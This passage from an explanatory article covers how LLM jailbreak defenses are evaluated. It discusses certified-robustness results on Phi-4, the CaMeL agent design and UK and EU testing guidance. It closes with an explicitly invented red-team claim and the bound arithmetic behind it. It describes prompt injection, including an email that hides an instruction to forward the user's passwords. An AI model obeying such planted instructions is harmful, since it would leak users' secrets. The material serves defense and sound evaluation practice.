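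There is reason to doubt Pratap and colleagues' other conclusion, that defenses can make models less safe. They base it mainly on Microsoft's Phi-4, where attacks succeeded 38% of the time with SmoothLLM and 24% with no defense. But attacks on Phi-4 succeeded only 11% of the time with the study's odd-text filter, which never flagged anything and so can't have changed the results. Since the rate fell 13 points with a filter that did nothing, a 14-point rise with SmoothLLM isn't convincing evidence of harm. The safer conclusion is that neither certificate protected these models against attacks that broke its assumption.

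Both theorems are still true. A company that advertises "certified robustness" should state the assumption in the same sentence, because customers will otherwise think the certificate covers every jailbreak.

### Limiting what an attack can do

Designers of AI agents can also accept that hidden instructions will sometimes fool a model, and limit the damage. CaMeL does this by separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of actions. The reading model can extract information from emails and web pages, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from.

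Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date of a meeting in an email and add it to a calendar. The plan has two steps, reading the email and creating a calendar entry. If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords, the model that reads it may treat the instruction as genuine, but the plan has no step for forwarding anything. The defense doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so rewording the instruction won't help the attacker.

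The attacker can still influence the information the agent uses. The hidden text might give the wrong date, and the agent would enter it in the calendar. If the user had asked the agent to send a file to an address in the email, the attacker could try to substitute another address. The software therefore needs rules about which information may go where, and someone has to write them correctly. Tightening the rules to close gaps will also block some legitimate tasks.

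A developer can make a precise claim about such a design, for example that text in an email can't cause the agent to send anything to a new recipient. Testers can then check the rules and the software directly. The approach offers little protection when the harm is in a chatbot's answer.

### What official guidance asks for

The UK AI Security Institute's voluntary guidance for developers, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, sets out five steps and comes with a template of questions to answer. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, then describes the safeguards it plans to use. These include measures that block harmful replies, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and procedures for keeping both effective.

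The developer then gathers evidence, which can come from red-teaming, fixed test sets or automated attacks. The AI Security Institute wants outsiders either to run some of the tests or to assess the developer's results. The developer also plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear after launch. Finally, it writes an argument that all this is enough, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a redacted version.

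The UK guidance covers issues that the rules for image classifiers left out. Researchers testing a classifier in a laboratory didn't have to consider account bans or what would happen six months after launch. But the guidance is less strict about evidence. It accepts fixed test sets, while Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attacks that don't adapt to be "of very limited utility". A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still rely too heavily on an old list of prompts.

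The five steps also don't include a pass mark, so the developer decides whether its own evidence is sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* goes further by giving an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. The example uses red-teaming results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need. That estimate is more useful to someone deciding on a release than knowing only that testers found a jailbreak.

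The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. But the Act itself doesn't set an attacker's budget, a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so two developers could comply with tests of very different strength.

### Rewriting a showcase as a claim

Suppose a company shows a screenshot of its assistant refusing a question about weapons, with the caption "Our new filter stops jailbreaks." With proper testing, it could replace the caption with something like this invented example:

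> Four outside testers spent a total of 160 hours attacking version 3.2 of our assistant, with the same safeguards that customers get. They knew how the filter works and saw every refusal, but did not have the filter's parameters. Before they began, we drew 300 harmful requests at random from a larger collection. The testers could make up to ten attempts at each. Our judge flagged three replies, but two experts found nothing harmful in them, so we confirmed no breaches. The judge catches about 90% of breaches. We are 95% confident that these testers, with the same effort per request, would succeed on fewer than 1.1% of the requests in our collection. The same version refused 12 of 1,000 ordinary harmless requests (1.2%, 95% interval 0.7% to 2.1%).

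With no breaches found in 300 random requests, the upper bound on the breach rate is 0.99%. Dividing by 0.9 to allow for breaches the judge misses raises it to 1.1%. If the company measured the judge on only 100 known breaches, the judge's true detection rate could be as low as 83%, and the bound would be 1.2%.

The bound also applies only to the collection as a whole. If the 300 requests included 60 about biology, the bound for biology alone would be 5.4%. A company that wants to make a claim about biology has to test more biology requests.

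The phrase "these testers" matters more than the exact percentage, because the 300 requests are a fair sample of the collection but the four testers are only one team. If they had thought of one more trick, it might have been a universal jailbreak that worked on most of the 300 requests. The calculation gives no upper bound on the chance that another team will find such a trick. The claim has to include the testers' skill, their knowledge of the filter and the hours they spent so that readers can judge that chance.

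The false-refusal rate shows how often the filter blocks harmless requests, and the version number limits the claim to the system that the testers attacked. If the company retrains the filter, even to fix a weakness, it can't claim the 1.1% for version 3.3 without a new test.
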